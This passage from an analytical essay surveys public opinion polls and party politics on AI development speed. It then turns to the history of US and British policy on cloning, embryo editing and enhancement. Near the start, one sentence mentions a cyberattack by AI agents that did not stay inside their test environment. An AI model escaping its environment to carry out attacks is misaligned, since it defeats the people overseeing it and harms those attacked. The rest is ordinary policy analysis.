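Interests are the most obvious influence, since investors and campaigners may both pick whichever story suits a position they already hold. Party politics is another influence. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in 2025, long before he called himself the "Hoax Buster". His posts of September 2026 therefore expressed a policy he already had.

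Events also change people's minds. Amodei moved towards a slowdown after a summer of faster progress and a cyberattack by AI agents, and gave those as his reasons. People can misreport why they changed their minds, but the order of events fits his account. More frightening language probably would not have persuaded him if the agents had stayed inside their test environment.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same people over months, expose some of them to one side's language, and measure how far apart their opinions were and how much they disliked the other side. They could also examine whether people on social media became more hostile after adopting a label such as "e/acc", or were just as hostile before. The experiments described above were shorter and measured different things. They show that a few paragraphs can shift what people fear and which policies they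 support, usually by a small amount. It is therefore plausible that years of race talk and hostile names have deepened the division, particularly among people who read them constantly, but the experiments are far from showing that the stories caused it.

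## Whether voters and parties divide the same way

The founders and authors divide into those who want AI to go faster and those who want it slowed or stopped, but far more American adults think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. In late September 2026, about ten days after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, the AP-NORC polling centre asked 2,140 of them about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast and 8% too slow.

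### How many people want AI to go faster

The size of the accelerationist minority depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) report answers to much the same question as AP-NORC's. Other pollsters made people choose between two options. A Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) offered a careful approach or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) offered slow development that gets AI right or quick breakthroughs with mistakes along the way. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) covers regulation instead of speed, and the options were strict rules because of the risks or minimal rules to promote innovation.

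| Survey | Date | Faster or freer | Slower or stricter | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | 1% | 65% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 2% | 63% | 35% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | 8% | 64% | 28% |
| Balara (Fox News) | December 2025 | 2 in 10 | 8 in 10 | – |
| Axios | May 2025 | 23% | 77% | – |
| Rutgers University | August 2026 | 25% | 59% | 16% |

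Between 1% and 25% of Americans therefore take the accelerationist side, depending on the question. People who were content with the present pace could say so in the first three surveys, but in the next two they had to pick a side, and some evidently chose faster development. Mentioning China does not seem to have raised support for faster development much, since Fox News mentioned it and got about the same result as Axios, which did not.

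The side that wants slower AI development is the larger one in every survey, but its members want different things, from a few more rules to a worldwide ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The poll suggests that the typical American's view is closer to Amodei's than to Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's.

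Only a question with graded answers can show whether opinion gathers at two extremes. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults on whether to pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Of the respondents, 36% strongly favoured the pause, 31% somewhat favoured it, 17% were unsure, 11% somewhat opposed it and about 5% strongly opposed it. These answers cluster at the favourable end, whereas a polarised public's would cluster at both ends.

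The question probably exaggerated support, because respondents were told that some experts had proposed a pause but not that others opposed one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such measures, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That is close to Verasight's figure, so the institute's views may not have distorted its result much. But both questions were about a pause that would end once something reassuring had happened, which is easier to accept than a permanent ban.

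### Party differences that changed direction

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the two parties are now about equally concerned. In Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019), 41% of adults supported developing AI, and Republicans were among the groups more likely to oppose it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew surveys that asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share of Republicans who were more concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

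Several analysts concluded that opinion on AI did not divide along party lines. In February, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) drew this conclusion from a set of Ipsos data. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) wrote that AI "is not a polarized issue", though it found that the parties differed on whether they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

AP-NORC later found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. This result is not directly comparable with Pew's from fifteen months earlier, because Pew asked about concern and AP-NORC asked about speed. When YouGov asked about speed at the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only 5 points.

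Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. Trump had spent September attacking the warnings, and one account of sorting holds that voters take their opinions from their party's leaders. The two polls may also differ in method. YouGov found younger adults slightly more relaxed than older ones about the pace of AI, while *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll. The young and the old are unlikely to have swapped positions in four months, so some of the difference between the polls, and perhaps some of the change in the party gap, must come from how the pollsters worked. If one pollster had asked the same question before and after September, the results would have shown whether Republicans changed their minds.

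Even in the poll with the larger gap, party poorly predicts what someone thinks. If the two parties were equal in size, party would explain about 5% of the variance in AP-NORC's answers and 0.3% in YouGov's, compared with 100% in the imaginary country whose parties stood at 4 and 6. Among the Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll who were worried about speed, guessing that each person was a Democrat would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

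Republicans also disagree among themselves more than Democrats do. Three-quarters of Democrats give the same answer about speed, whereas Republicans split 54 to 46.

The parties differ more over what the government should do, but often in ways that have little to do with AI and might appear in polls on other subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Democrats cared more about limiting harm to the environment, and Republicans about economic growth and competing with China. A May 2026 Fox News poll (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate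 AI effectively in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union.

Pollsters can also produce a party split by leaving out an answer. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked voters which party would handle AI better, without offering "neither" as an option. The Democrats were chosen by 51% and the Republicans by 46%, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. AP-NORC let people say "neither", and 39% did. In each party, only about half preferred their own side and roughly three in ten trusted neither. Fox News's question had much the same defect as de Garis's show of hands, because it split people into two nearly equal groups and hid widespread doubt.

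### Companies and jobs

Opinions of AI companies show the clearest movement towards a party split. Each year the polling firm Harris scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had widened too. Among Republicans, 44% said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

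Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of one point and a much better reputation than OpenAI. If voters were following the quarrel between accelerationists and "doomers", Republicans ought to dislike the company whose head warns most about AI, especially since Anthropic had angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most voters either had not noticed or did not hold it against the company. The poll was taken before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, so the next one will be a better test.

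Opinions of business in general changed differently, apparently more by age than by party. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Republicans were still the most trusting political group.

Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans, but the difference may not be political. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said at the start of 2026 that they used AI frequently at work. Among people with the same level of education, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Among those who also had the same kind of job in the same industry, Republicans used AI slightly more. Democrats are more likely to be graduates and to work in offices where AI is useful, which is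 enough to account for the difference.

Bloom and Makridis could not account for the partisan gap in fear of losing one's job. Democrats and Republicans were equally afraid until the end of 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had opened by early 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people in work that year and found a much wider gap, with 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The two results need not conflict, because Annenberg also asked about losing hours, which is less serious than losing a job, and counted people who were only somewhat worried.

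Evidence of an earlier division comes from a YouGov survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes how she and her colleagues sorted the respondents into four groups by what they expected AI to do to the economy:

- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think it will replace them.
- Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
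- Uncertains do not know.

Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein and colleagues conclude that such beliefs already divide voters along party lines and that politicians could easily exploit them.

That result is hard to reconcile with Bloom and Makridis, who found no party gap in fear for one's own job until two years later. But the surveys covered different people, and someone can expect AI to replace workers in general without fearing for their own job. The groups are also partly a product of the method, latent class analysis, which groups people who answer many questions alike and will do so even if opinions vary gradually across respondents. None of the four groups corresponds to accelerationists or to humanist opponents; a Substituter, for example, might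 welcome the end of work.

### What happens when politicians take up the subject

Critch and Krueger feared that AI would become politicised as climate change did. An experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this might not happen easily. In late 2024, the researchers gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either an invented political statement about AI and automation or no statement. One version promised new jobs and higher productivity, another warned of worse conditions and fewer jobs, and a third gave both sides. Readers could then offer to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

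The optimistic statement reduced the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. People moved more when they read the statement that contradicted their initial opinion of AI, so those who had begun with good and bad opinions came closer together. The statements also made readers less willing to sign the more extreme petitions. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, and about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

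This is the best evidence so far on whether political talk about AI polarises the public, and it suggests that it does not. Its main weakness is that the statements were not attributed to real politicians, so readers could not follow a leader they trusted. An experiment that put Trump's name on one statement and a leading Democrat's on the other would test Critch and Krueger's fear directly. Battiston and colleagues also asked about jobs rather than extinction.

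In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed respondents real quotations with the names removed. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, and drew extra respondents from five Republican states and Michigan.

| Unnamed speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agree | Disagree |
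|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | – |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

Toscano and Stone call Andreessen's statement polarising, but 37% of voters neither agreed nor disagreed with it. The rest split almost evenly, which does not show that either side felt strongly. They also say that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism, but more people agreed than disagreed with Sacks, whose quotation is the clearest statement of accelerationist policy among the five. Voters seem to accept some of the practical case for speed but to be less keen on the philosophy. The pope's statement was the easiest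 to agree with, since hardly anybody opposes moral discernment.

In a second test, Toscano and Stone described an imaginary congressional candidate with a randomly chosen party and AI policy. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral towards candidates who would stop states from regulating AI, but those in the specially sampled states were more hostile, most of all in Michigan and Louisiana. As Toscano and Stone admit, people are bad at predicting what would change their vote, so the comparison between policies is more trustworthy than the size of any effect.

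### Seven countries

American parties are unusual, so evidence from other countries is helpful. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority either to governments or to technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices without asking directly.

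Safety mattered most to people's choices. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a gap roughly four times as large as for either of the other features. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. The preference was clear but not overwhelming. On average, people rated even the innovation-first proposals above the midpoint of the scale, so few seem to have regarded the option they rejected as intolerable.

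When Lundgren and Tallberg pooled data from seven countries, they found that people's position on the left or right made no difference to the kind of regulation they wanted. People's preferences did vary with how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them. Pooling could have hidden a division within one country, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI naturally divides left from right.

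They did find a division by social position. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else did. These were well-paid professionals, not founders of AI companies, but the difference is in the direction critics of the industry would expect. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* describes a similar gap in Canada, where 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents held systematically different beliefs about how AI affects firms, consumers and workers.

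### Opinions on human enhancement

None of these surveys is about improving human beings, and Pew's two main surveys on that subject predate ChatGPT. In 2016 Pew asked about 4,700 American adults how they would feel about brain chips that made healthy people think better. Of those asked, 69% said they would be worried and 34% enthusiastic, with some people saying both. For gene editing that gave babies a much lower risk of serious disease, 68% were worried and 49% enthusiastic, again with some overlap. Most very religious people thought that such techniques crossed a line by meddling with nature, while most of the least religious did not.

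In November 2021 Pew asked about 10,000 adults whether widespread use of brain chips and of gene editing to prevent disease in babies would be good for society. On brain chips, 56% said it would be a bad idea, 13% said a good idea, and the rest were unsure. On gene editing, 30% said good and 30% said bad, while the largest group, 39%, did not know.

Americans were thus much more willing to prevent illness than to enhance healthy people. Francis Fukuyama wanted regulators to distinguish between the two, but Bostrom thinks the distinction is arbitrary. More of the public agreed with the bioconservatives about brain chips than about genes, though opinions may have changed since Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in 2024. To find out whether the public contains transhumanists and humanists as the authors understand them, a pollster would need to ask the same people about enhancement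 and superintelligence and report how their answers correlate.

### Alliances across party lines

Prominent people hold stronger opinions than most voters, but they do not divide neatly by party either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

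The conditions for ending the ban made this breadth possible. A cautious transhumanist can sign because the ban would end once scientists know how to build a superintelligence safely. Someone who hopes the ban never ends can also sign if they doubt that the public or the scientists will ever agree. The coalition's members want the same law for now, but if the conditions were met they would disagree about whether to lift it, much as Torres and Yudkowsky would.

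The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 again drew support from both left and right. Such signatures show that a position has some supporters in each party, but not how many, because people who refuse to sign leave no record.

The argument has been fiercest inside the Republican coalition. Trump, Sacks and Andreessen want fewer restraints on AI companies. Bannon and Hawley, who have supported Trump on much else, think those companies are working against ordinary Americans. Both wings have tried to win the president over, and in May 2026 the campaign group Humans First wrote to him to make its case. In September Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, debated in Dallas with Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. Both men are on the right, but they argued over whether to trust the people building AI, a question that most political journalists would have expected to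 divide the right from the left.

The oddest alliance dates from 18 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. Both groups can accept that accusation, safety researchers because they want Anthropic to stop building such AI and accelerationists because they want it to stop warning about it. They agreed about one company's conduct, but a bill to slow AI down would have divided them. Bannon and Rice, by contrast, had put their names to the same policy.

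### Which kind of polarisation the surveys show

American voters show little sign of issue polarisation over AI. Most lean the same way, and few hold extreme accelerationist views on any poll measure. There is some sign of sorting by party, but the parties changed places between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that neither has a settled position on AI. Gaps have opened since then over OpenAI, jobs and perhaps speed, with Republicans mostly the more comfortable party. These gaps are small compared with those on older party issues. If they keep growing in the same direction, the country will begin to look like the one Critch and Krueger described.

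Words such as "decel" and "murder" seem more likely to produce affective polarisation than any other kind, and nobody appears to have measured it for AI. Studies of party politics usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A person's polarisation score is their rating of their own side minus their rating of the other. A pollster could do the same for AI by asking people to rate those who want it developed faster and those who want it stopped.

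The closest available polls measure feelings about AI or about Trump, rather than about people on the other side of the debate. Rutgers University found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but a person can be angry about a technology without disliking people who favour it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of them would disapprove of his handling of any issue. Most people may also not think of themselves as belonging to a side. If so, a feeling thermometer would detect very little hostility among the public and a great deal among the few thousand people who argue about AI every day.

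## What the dispute did to policy on human enhancement

The US Congress and the British Parliament voted on cloning and embryo research long before they had to consider superintelligence. Their decisions over 25 years show how much influence transhumanists and bioconservatives have had on the law. The bioconservatives had an early success in 2001, when the US president asked one of their leading thinkers for advice.

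### The President's Council on Bioethics

On 9 August 2001 George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. Scientists obtain new lines by destroying embryos a few days old, and Bush did not want taxpayers to fund that. He also announced a new Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass (White House text, The American Presidency Project). Smith (2010), who opposes embryo research, notes that Bush, in his memoir, calls a conversation with Kass "a defining moment" in the decision. But Bush already had strong anti-abortion commitments and might have chosen a similar policy without Kass.

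The council's 18 members included Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel, two of the best-known critics of enhancement, and membership gave them an official platform. The council had little power, however, because its founding order, *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (Federal Register, 2001), gave it only an advisory role. Bush (2001) also specified that the order created no enforceable rights.

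The council's first report, in July 2002, was on cloning. Every member wanted to ban the cloning of children. Ten of the 17 who took a position also wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven would have allowed it under regulation. In Congress, the House voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to ban both kinds of cloning, but many senators wanted to protect research. Opponents of abortion would not accept a bill that banned only the cloning of children, because it would have let scientists create embryos on condition that they destroyed them. The Senate passed neither version. Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning children, but the United States still has no federal statute against it.

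The council published *Beyond Therapy*, its report on enhancement, in October 2003, according to the list in The New Atlantis' *The President's Council on Bioethics*. The report covered choosing children's traits, behaviour-altering drugs for children, performance drugs for athletes, life extension, and drugs that change mood or memory. It also discussed what people might lose by getting what they wanted, and recommended no legislation. It does not seem to have led to any federal rule on enhancement. The closest candidate is a 2004 act that tightened controls on steroids, but a doping scandal in baseball and athletics is enough to explain that act. American doctors could still prescribe stimulants to healthy adults, and fertility clinics could still let parents choose a child's sex.

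In February 2004 the White House declined to reappoint Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, to the President's Council on Bioethics. She had opposed the council's proposed moratorium on research cloning and complained that its drafts misdescribed the science, including research on ageing. The ethicist William F. May left at the same time. Leon Kass, the council's chairman, denied any political motive and said the council was turning from reproduction to neuroscience. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the choice of replacements, since two of the three had publicly criticised abortion or embryo research. The dispute made the council look partisan, but it was about embryos, and no member lost a seat for defending enhancement.

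The laws that followed were also about embryos. Bush twice vetoed bills to widen stem-cell funding, and Barack Obama lifted the limits in 2009 and disbanded the council a few months later. In 2006 Congress made it a crime to use tissue from a fetus gestated for research, which resembled a proposal in a later council report. The encyclopaedia entry *President's Council on Bioethics* describes the abortion debate as the political background to the affair. Kass got results where his views coincided with those of the anti-abortion movement, but hardly any where he argued his own case against perfecting human beings.

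### The rider on embryo editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. Since 2015 the US Congress has blocked such editing with a rider, a clause attached to a spending act that is mainly about something else.

A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. Simply forbidding officials to read applications would therefore have let trials go ahead. The rider's fiscal 2026 version, in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, instead treats any application involving heritable changes to an embryo as "not received", so the 30 days never start. The rider does not stop privately funded laboratory work. It also expires with the spending act unless Congress renews it, as Cohen and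 Adashi (2016) explained in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*.

American officials had refused to consider such experiments long before that. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* traces the policy to a 1985 statement by an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. The institutes' director repeated it in April 2015, shortly after Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

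House Republicans proposed the rider two months later. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, reported that their bill also required the FDA to have a committee that included religious experts review a scientific report on embryos with three genetic parents. When Obama signed the spending act in December, the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed the rider as the act's only new pro-life item in *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*.

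The rider's survival in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House, suggests that its support extended beyond abortion politics. A subcommittee dropped it, but on 4 June the full Appropriations Committee put it back with support from both parties. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that two senior Democrats came to accept it. Nita Lowey did so despite disliking a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of individual cases. Sanford Bishop, who had removed the rider, decided that it was a useful safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a breast cancer survivor who carries a genetic mutation, objected.

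Seven months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Scientific American reported that Robert Aderholt, the Republican who wrote the rider, argued for it in 2019 by saying that editing had "too many unknowns". Marcy Darnovsky, whose Center for Genetics and Society supports abortion rights, also wanted to keep it. In *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (2019), she pointed out that the rider brought US rules closer to those of most other developed countries.

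Abortion politics explains who wrote the American rider and when, but fear of a reckless experiment better explains why it has lasted. China, where abortion does not divide political parties, also made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo, and Britain bans it too.

Scientific bodies had less influence than their prominence suggests. An international summit in December 2015 opposed heritable editing until the safety questions were resolved and there was a consensus, but the House had already drafted the rider by then. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts that in 2017 the US National Academies concluded that such editing might one day be justified for serious disease, though not for enhancement. Congress kept renewing the rider unchanged, and its members quoted the scientists' caution but ignored their conditions for going ahead.

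### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a few dozen genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors take the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilisation, and put it into a donor's egg whose own nuclear DNA they have removed. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and a tiny fraction from the donor, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

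Britain already had an institution that could handle mitochondrial replacement. Since 1991 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority had licensed fertility clinics and embryo research under a law passed after years of argument about the status of the embryo. *Mitochondrial replacement approaches*, a scientific review, describes years of discussion and consultation under the authority's guidance. Expert panels examined safety several times. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the technique by 382 to 128 in a free vote, and the regulations took effect that October. Clinics still needed a licence and the authority's approval for each patient. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born under the regulations.

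Britain had bioconservatives too. Catholic bishops opposed mitochondrial donation, the Church of England wanted more research first, and some members of Parliament predicted it would lead to designer babies. Doctors, medical charities and families who had lost children, rather than transhumanists, made the successful case for it. These advocates won partly by keeping enhancement out of the argument, stressing that mitochondrial genes do not affect a child's looks or personality.

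American scientists reached a similar view in February 2016, when an expert committee gave guarded approval for trials. The committee wanted to restrict them at first to male embryos, because sons do not pass on mitochondria. But it had called the procedure a "heritable genetic modification", the phrase used in the rider, and the FDA said it could not consider any trial. *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy* treats that choice of words as a serious oversight. The FDA might have applied the rider whatever the committee called the procedure, because a daughter would inherit the change.

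It would be too simple to describe Britain as permissive and the United States as strict.

| Practice | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a child | No federal statute | Banned |
| Mitochondrial donation | Blocked by the rider | Licensed case by case |
| Implanting an embryo with edited nuclear DNA | Blocked by the rider | Banned |
| Choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence | No federal rule | Clinics may not offer it |

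The United States, where Kass and Sandel served on the President's Council on Bioethics, has no rule on embryo testing, the practice that comes closest to what they feared. British clinics may test embryos only for medical conditions that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has approved.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several American companies announced in 2025 that they wanted to edit embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) names Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Manhattan Genomics has since closed, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics in March 2026. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has invested in Preventive.

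Transhumanist ideas have clearly had an influence here. In June 2025 about 100 people met to discuss the future of human reproduction at Lighthaven, a centre in Berkeley used by the rationalist movement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the organisers, told Undark that AI will probably destroy the world and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing this. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed something similar.

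The embryo-editing companies mostly talk about disease, but few couples need editing to avoid passing one on. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease. If they produce five embryos, the chance that all five are affected is 1 in 1,024, so doctors can nearly always test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing is essential only if every embryo is bound to inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have it. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. Max Berry, a biologist and entrepreneur, concluded on a slide at Lighthaven that "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Many critics of editing suspect the same. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, sees a wider medical use for women who produce only two or three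 embryos, some of them affected.

Safety is still the main obstacle to embryo editing. Editing may change some of an embryo's cells and not others, and doctors can remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result does not prove that the rest are sound. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. But the technique is improving. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) describes a Columbia University study, published that June, in which researchers edited embryos without the chromosome damage seen with earlier methods. The Center for Genetics and Society republished a column by a writer who had heard from scientists privately in favour of a more liberal approach.

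In *‘There is no way to stop this’*, Kleeman (2026) reports Tie's claim that nobody can stop embryo editing. Accelerationists say the same of superintelligence. Other entrepreneurs have talked of going abroad, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. Moving would avoid the American rules, but the interest in moving suggests that those rules still work in the United States. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Origin was still trying to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

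Embryo selection needs no such campaign, because the rider covers only modified embryos. Nucleus Genomics, which had a co-author on the Columbia study, has offered since 2025 to rank a couple's embryos by traits that include predicted IQ. The likely gain is small. If a genetic score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, and half of the variation in scores occurs between siblings, picking the highest-scoring of five embryos would add about 2.8 points on average. Congress has never regulated fertility clinics closely, partly because any bill would reopen the argument about embryos. Parents are therefore free to buy this weak form of enhancement, and the two camps' arguments had little to do with it.

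That argument may yet lead to limits on embryo selection through limits on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) itself. In July 2026, *Texas GOP Hopes to Ban IVF, Surrogacy in Next Year’s Legislative Session* (Seamon, 2026) described the party's plans. *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws’ Unknowns* (Weinstock, 2026) found patients and clinics worried by state laws that treat embryos or fetuses as persons. A ban on IVF would end embryo selection and editing in Texas, but it would also prevent infertile couples with no interest in enhancement from using IVF.

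The rider's future is uncertain. On 4 June 2026, the House voted 213 to 210 to pass a fiscal 2027 spending bill that repeats the rider, according to LegiScan's *US HB8646* (2026), but that vote was on the whole bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *2026 Repro Wrap Up* (Davis, Lubinsky and colleagues, 2026). Because Democrats helped to restore the rider in 2019, their victory is a poor guide to whether it will survive.

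### Experimental drugs and brain implants

Transhumanists have had their clearest success in Montana. "Right to try" laws let dying patients take drugs that the FDA has not approved. In 2023 Montana dropped the requirement that the patient be ill, and a law signed in May 2025 set up licences for clinics that sell experimental treatments. Duane Morris (2025) noted that the 2025 law passed with bipartisan support. Campaigners for longer life had lobbied for it, using Max More's old argument about delayed drugs. *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (Hamzelou, 2026) reports that a company can now pay $12,500 to have a state board review a drug after preliminary tests, sometimes on as few as ten healthy people. *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* reports that three prominent figures from the longevity movement have joined the board.

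Transhumanists won with help from legislators who did not necessarily share their wish for much longer lives. Many Montana legislators distrust federal regulators and like the idea of medical business coming to the state. Tie hopes to use laws of this kind to get round the federal limits on embryos, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Montana's law would be awkward to use this way, because it requires preliminary tests on people, which the rider prevents an American company from legally starting.

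Brain implants have reached patients without a comparable fight. The FDA regulates them as medical devices and has let Neuralink test its implant on people with paralysis. A device's benefits must outweigh its risks, and brain surgery is much easier to justify for someone who cannot move than for a healthy person who wants a better memory. This safety rule therefore separates treatment from enhancement roughly as Fukuyama wanted, but it does not depend on his theory of human nature and, unlike his rule, would permit more enhancement if the surgery became safe. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 to protect data collected from people's nervous systems, but these concern privacy and would apply equally to patients and healthy users.

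### The division that mattered

Americans were deeply divided over the moral status of embryos throughout these years, increasingly along party lines, but they never divided by party over enhancement. The failure to ban cloning shows that a polarised dispute can defeat a measure both sides want, if the measure touches the question that divides them. The rider survived because people could support it for different reasons, and because it was renewed each year, so they did not have to agree on a permanent rule. Britain settled more questions in detail, but it had created its licensing body 24 years before the vote on mitochondria. The two countries also differ in religion, health care and party discipline, so the comparison cannot show that a licensing body would have calmed the American argument.

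Transhumanists and bioconservatives may have had little effect on policy because there was so little to regulate. Nobody could safely make a child cleverer by editing an embryo in 2003, and that is still true, so legislators can oppose the practice on safety grounds alone. If a company makes it safe, Congress will have to decide whether it accepts Kass's objection to manufacturing children, a decision it has so far been able to avoid.

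## What the dispute has done to AI law

Legislators could put off a decision about enhanced children because no clinic could yet produce them. They had less time with AI because companies were already selling the systems the camps were arguing about. Since 2024, governors, senators and a president have had to accept or reject particular AI rules.

### How to tell whether the camps mattered

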